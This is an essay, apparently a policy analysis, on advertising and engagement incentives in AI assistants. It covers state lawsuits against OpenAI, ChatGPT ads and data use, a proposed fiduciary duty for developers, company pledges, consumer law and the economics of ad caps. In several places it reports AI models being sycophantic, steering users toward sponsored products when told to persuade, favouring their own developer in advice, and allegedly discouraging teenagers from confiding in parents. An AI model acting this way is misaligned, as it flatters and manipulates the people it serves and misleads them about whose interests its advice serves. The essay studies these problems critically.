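On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it claimed ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI works to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they make roughly the same argument.

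Florida had made a similar case in June, arguing that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to maximise engagement and subscription revenue (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*). Oregon sued OpenAI over child safety in November (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) includes OpenAI's reply. The company says that it has built protections for children, that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

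The allegation concerns the heaviest users, so the average doesn't refute it. If 95 teenagers spend 5 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5 spend three hours, the average is still under 14 minutes. But the states' inference is weak too. Sycophancy can arise without any commercial motive, so finding it in a product does not prove that the company wanted engagement. Internal records could prove it, for example by showing that managers chose a more flattering version because it brought people back. Neither an audit nor a benchmark can provide that evidence of intent. New York has subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on user engagement, retention and advertising, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

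### One conversation, three uses

The Google report on advanced assistants predicts that developers will seek ever more access to information about users' lives. Suppose someone asks for help choosing a mattress and mentions a bad back, a new flat and a budget of €600. The assistant needs these details to answer well. If it remembers them, it can suggest a suitable desk chair next month. The developer can also train later models on the conversation, and a bed company would pay to reach this person today. The user gave the details to get an answer and has little way to tell how else they are used.

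According to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026), OpenAI currently chooses ads in ChatGPT using only the topic of the conversation and the user's general location and type of device. If users agree to further personalisation, it also uses their activity in ChatGPT, including ads they have interacted with and context from their conversations. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but no chats or personal details, so OpenAI can earn money from what a conversation reveals without sharing the conversation.

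In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* reported that OpenAI said it had no current interest in putting ads into ChatGPT's conversations, and advised readers to be skeptical. The first ads appeared 15 months later. The same article describes Microsoft's plan to base ads in its Copilot assistant on the whole session instead of only the latest message.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's default setting lets OpenAI use conversations, however sensitive, to improve the model. It also alleges that the memory feature, introduced in 2024 and on by default, draws users into engaging more. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update partly supports the second allegation. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The eight states separately allege that OpenAI collected children's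 data without proper consent.

The more serious charge is that ChatGPT draws information out of people. Florida says that users often reveal details of their health, finances and relationships because ChatGPT prompts them to. According to Levy's report, Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends. Questions about private matters can be proper. For example, an assistant asked about back pain should find out how long it has lasted. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people disclosed more to humanlike agents, so a warm manner may increase the data a company collects even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

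### Telling benefit from capture

Heavy use may mean that an assistant is useful. Someone who practises Spanish with it for an hour a day is spending the hour well, and someone with a peanut allergy will be glad if it remembers the allergy when suggesting recipes. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier work that even companion apps can ease loneliness. A developer that treated every long session as a warning sign would make its product worse for these people.

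Time spent with an assistant doesn't show whether it is helping users or has merely hooked them. Satisfaction scores can't reliably show this either, since people liked the sycophantic GPT-4o in its trial. A developer could learn more by giving a feature to a random half of users, then comparing the two halves on how long they use the assistant and on something they wanted from it, such as their score in a Spanish exam. If the feature raises hours but not scores, it is probably capturing attention. The developer could also ask users a month later whether they were glad to have spent the time.

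A similar test would work for data collection. A developer could remove one kind of detail, such as income, from what the assistant remembers about a random group of users. Independent judges could then compare the answers given to this group with those given to other users, without knowing which were which. If the answers are just as good but advertising revenue falls, the developer was benefiting from the detail and users weren't. The same kind of comparison would show whether the assistant's personal questions improve its advice. OpenAI already runs randomised trials before it updates ChatGPT, so it could add these measures. Outside researchers mostly can't run such tests, because they don't control the product's features or its usage records.

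## Which safeguards have been proposed, and would they work?

The Google report on advanced assistants advises developers to look beyond what users say they prefer, to study how assistants affect users and society over time, and to let the public help choose the principles that assistants follow. Outsiders could most easily check whether a company had followed the advice on long-term study, because tracking users for six months, for example, is a specific action. The other two recommendations are vaguer, so almost any product team could say it had looked beyond preferences, and a company could report that it had consulted the public after holding one workshop.

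The report's chapter on trust separates trust in an assistant's competence from trust that it is acting for the user. Users need evidence for both, from the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside oversight. The privacy chapter's test is whether information flows as people would expect in the setting where they shared it. If someone mentions back pain while choosing a mattress, an auditor could trace whether that information reaches the advertising system, though people would still disagree about which uses are acceptable. The evaluation chapter recommends that developers study people using the assistant and its wider social effects, as well as testing the model alone. This recommendation is specific enough to show when a company has skipped a kind of test, but it doesn't define a failing result.

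### Do developers owe users loyalty?

A fiduciary duty would be stricter. Lange bases the case for one on how people use assistants over months. The developer keeps discretion over things that affect the user's welfare, and the user is vulnerable because they can't check how it uses that discretion. Users also come to rely on the developer's judgment as they share their history and build the assistant into their routines.

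Discretion over someone's interests isn't enough to create a fiduciary duty, since employers have it over employees without being their fiduciaries. The duty also requires an undertaking, which is a stated or implied commitment to serve someone's interests that this person has good reason to count on. Lange thinks developers make this commitment through design, by building assistants that seem attentive to users and invite their reliance. Fiduciary law often treats such an undertaking as binding even when the contract, in this case the terms of service, disclaims it. A general-purpose assistant that someone has customised and used for months would meet the threshold, though a tool built for single sessions might not.

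Critics are most likely to reject the claim about design, since a shop assistant can be attentive without becoming the customer's trustee, and a chatbot's warmth may be only a style. But customers know who pays the shop assistant and rarely discuss their debts or marriage with one, whereas chatbot users may confide such things without knowing who pays for the advice.

Once the threshold is met, the developer has four duties:

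- **Loyalty.** The developer must not put its own interests, or an advertiser's, above the user's.
- **Care.** It must find out whether long use is harming people. A developer that could detect a slowly building harm and doesn't look is in breach, even if it could not have prevented the harm.
- **Good faith.** It may revise the assistant only for purposes that fit the relationship users signed up for. Suppose a developer makes its assistant argue with users more, at a cost to its own revenue, because it thinks this is good for them. Lange counts that as a breach if users never authorised it, although legal and safety requirements can justify a change.
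- **Candour.** It must disclose important facts at the start and whenever they change. A warning at sign-up that the assistant tends to flatter is too little, because people forget it or assume that the present answer is an exception.

On Lange's account, a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if no user is worse off, because the wrong lies in making decisions under the conflict. This would help a reviewer who found that a retention target had shaped training, since they would not also have to find a user who lost money. But Lange also allows commercial interests to be present as long as they don't take priority over the user's. The two statements are hard to reconcile when an assistant uses commission to break a tie between two €150 hotel rooms. On the stricter reading, the developer is in breach even though nobody paid more.

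Under Lange's rule, a developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and otherwise stop the activity. A booking assistant's developer could eliminate the conflict between hotels by charging them all the same flat fee. If fees differ, it could neutralise the conflict by hiding them from the model and from the staff who decide how the model ranks rooms. For conflicts over engagement, Lange proposes separate teams for retention and design, independent review of training, records of why the company made each decision, and named people who answer for it. These conflicts are harder to handle than those in finance, because a financial adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, whereas training may optimise the assistant directly for engagement.

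The proposal has two main predecessors. In 2016, the law professor Jack Balkin argued that online services that hold people's data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. In 2020, Anthony Aguirre and colleagues proposed "AI loyalty". They consider a system more loyal the more its designers minimise and reveal conflicts of interest and put users first.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's idea in 2019. They argued that some companies' business models conflict with users' interests too deeply for a duty to repair, that courts could hardly enforce the duty across whole platforms, and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger remedies such as competition law. In response, Lange covers only long-term assistants, asks for changes inside companies instead of individual lawsuits, and treats the duty as an addition to regulation. The narrower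 scope makes the duty easier to apply but doesn't answer the first objection, since an assistant funded by ads has the kind of conflict Khan and Pozen described. Lange's answer must be the last part of the rule, which says the activity should stop, but companies are unlikely to apply that to themselves. Lange also concedes that developers might adopt the measures for show and leave the conflict intact.

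### What have the companies promised?

In January 2026, OpenAI set out five advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promised independent answers and private conversations. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent, puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue, and will always offer a way to avoid ads. These statements come close to the explicit promise that Lange otherwise has to infer from a product's design.

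OpenAI sells ChatGPT plans without ads, and free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. Anyone can check that these options exist, but it is much harder to check that answers are independent of advertising. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system selects the ads and another writes the replies. This makes it less likely that an advertiser's bid changes a reply directly, but it does not cover training. OpenAI could keep the two systems separate and still choose between two versions of a model partly by advertising revenue, which might favor the version that more often brings up things to buy.

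In its rulebook, described in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises to optimise answers for users, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It also promises never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. OpenAI acknowledges that such commitments go beyond directly measurable behaviour. It has published tests of whether models follow the rulebook, but tests of answers can't show what the company rewarded in training. The commitment on system messages also doesn't cover other companies' products, such as a travel site that runs an OpenAI model, which was the situation in the flight experiments.

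OpenAI's engagement promise is narrower than it sounds. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for. It also said it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Returning often does show that, but return visits are also a retention metric and so carry the conflict of interest that Lange describes.

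Meanwhile the incentive has grown. ChatGPT's ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. In September OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" (*Reimagining advertising with AI*), which let users who click an ad talk to a business-sponsored agent. The promise about ChatGPT's own answers doesn't obviously extend to such an agent. This matters because, in the e-book experiment, chatbots told to persuade more than doubled how often people chose sponsored books.

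Advertisers are getting outside checks sooner than users. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI is developing pilots with two measurement firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science. The firms would assess whether an ad's setting suits the brand, but not whether the ad changed the answer. An analyst told Digiday that OpenAI needs such verification because it won't show advertisers the chats. Users also need outside verification, because they can't see how the assistant is trained.

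Anthropic says in *Claude is a space to think* that its assistant Claude will stay free of ads, sponsored links and unrequested product placements. It argues that even ads kept separate from the answers reward engagement, and that such incentives tend to expand once a company has revenue targets to meet. Users can see whether there are ads, but hidden placements would be harder to detect. Anthropic could also reverse the policy, since it promises only to explain its reasons if it needs to revisit it.

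Removing ads doesn't remove every bias towards the developer. Anthropic goes too far when it says that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer", because a company that sells subscriptions still gains from keeping customers and from a good reputation. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses to guide training, says that Anthropic's interests should get no special weight in the advice Claude gives. Outsiders can test whether Claude follows this, and Betley and colleagues found Claude models favouring Anthropic in some answers.

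### What does the law require?

Some of these promises are enforceable. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If OpenAI let ads influence answers while denying it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could pursue the false claim without a new AI law. Failing to disclose a commission could also count as deceptive. FTC staff similarly wrote in a 2023 post, *The Luring Test*, that people should know when an AI product steers them towards a seller because of a commercial relationship.

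Steering is harder to challenge when the company discloses it. The FTC would probably have to show that the steering was unfair, meaning that it caused substantial injury which consumers could not reasonably avoid and which its benefits did not outweigh.

The FTC can also demand internal records. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Those subjects might lead to questions about how the companies use data, but they don't directly include sponsored advice.

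New American rules mostly concern children. Senator Edward Markey has introduced a Youth AI Privacy Act that would ban chatbot advertising to minors (Ji, Xu and Feng, *Monetizing Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI says it already shows no ads to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, so the bill would mainly make its existing policy compulsory. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbot operators to give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against reward tactics that encourage excessive use.

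The European Union has broader rules. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires companies to disclose clearly when a seller has paid for a higher ranking in search results. Legislators wrote this for lists of results, but it could plausibly cover an assistant that searches for hotels and proposes one. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Getting a user to spend an extra €20 on a room probably wouldn't be harmful enough to count, but pushing a payday loan on someone who can't pay the rent might be. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative and addictive design.

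### Would users be better off without ads?

A ban on ads would remove one conflict of interest, but some people might lose a useful free service. Ji and colleagues study this trade-off in a mathematical model of one company that offers several plans, each with its own quality, level of advertising and price. In the model, ads reduce the quality that users experience, either by distorting answers or by making people trust the answers less and share less information. The researchers cite a survey in which 27% of 1,000 US users said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation.

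In the model, a number θ between 0 and 1 represents how much each user values quality. When the company improves a cheap plan, it has to lower the prices of its expensive plans to keep some users from switching down. Economists account for this lost revenue with the "virtual value".

*v*(θ) = θ − (1 − *F*(θ))/*f*(θ)

where *F*(θ) is the share of users who value quality at θ or less and *f*(θ) is the density of users at θ. A company that relies only on subscriptions provides nothing useful to people whose virtual value is negative. If users are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *v*(θ) is 2θ − 1, and the company leaves out the lower half.

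Ads can change that, because they bring in revenue from people who would pay little, and bring in more if the assistant is good. Some users who would otherwise get nothing useful then benefit. But people on ad-free plans can end up paying more for the same service. Suppose a premium plan is worth €30 a month to a subscriber, and an €8 middle plan is worth €18. The middle plan would leave them €10 better off, so the company can charge at most €20 for premium. If ads reduce the middle plan's value to €14, it would leave them only €6 better off, and the premium price can rise to €24.

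For this reason, a moderate cap on ads can serve users better than either a ban or no limit. The cap makes the cheaper plans more useful, which holds down the premium price, and it leaves some of the ad revenue that pays for free service. Ji and colleagues show that this can happen, but not that it would happen for ChatGPT at any particular cap. The company in their model has no competitors, whereas ChatGPT has several. Users in the model also know what each plan is worth to them when they choose one. Users can't know this if their assistant conceals a commission, so the argument for allowing some ads doesn't support hidden steering.

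Paid plans protect only those who buy them, and in the audit of ChatGPT ads, accounts representing people on lower incomes were more likely to see ads. OpenAI's option to avoid ads by accepting a lower message limit helps people who can't pay, provided the limit is high enough to be useful. If the free and paid plans share a model, any commercial bias from training would also affect subscribers.

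### Which safeguards should come first?

Disclosure informs users but doesn't change the company's incentive or the model's advice. In the e-book experiment, users who saw labels still chose sponsored books far more often than users of ordinary search. Telling the model to serve only the customer reduced steering in most models but increased it in two. Users did best when they stated a clear criterion, but they shouldn't need special wording to get honest advice.

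A better disclosure rule would require an assistant that recommends a sponsored product to show the best unsponsored match beside it, with both prices. Regulators could check compliance by posing as customers. The rule would work best where products are easy to compare, and researchers should test whether people use a comparison they didn't ask for.

Developers could also stop deployers from hiding sponsorship. OpenAI has hard rules that deployers cannot override, and defaults, such as objectivity, that explicit instructions can override. It could add a hard rule that a model must tell users when it has been instructed to favour a seller. A developer acting alone might lose customers to a rival that allows hidden sponsorship, so a legal requirement for all developers would work better.

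Most importantly, the developer should keep advertising revenue and retention out of the scores it uses in training and out of decisions about which model to release, and it should record its reasons for those decisions. Lange's separate teams would help, but users need someone outside the company to confirm that the developer is doing this. OpenAI has already let four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It could give such assessors access to its training objectives, launch decisions and advertising experiments, and let them publish their findings without its approval.
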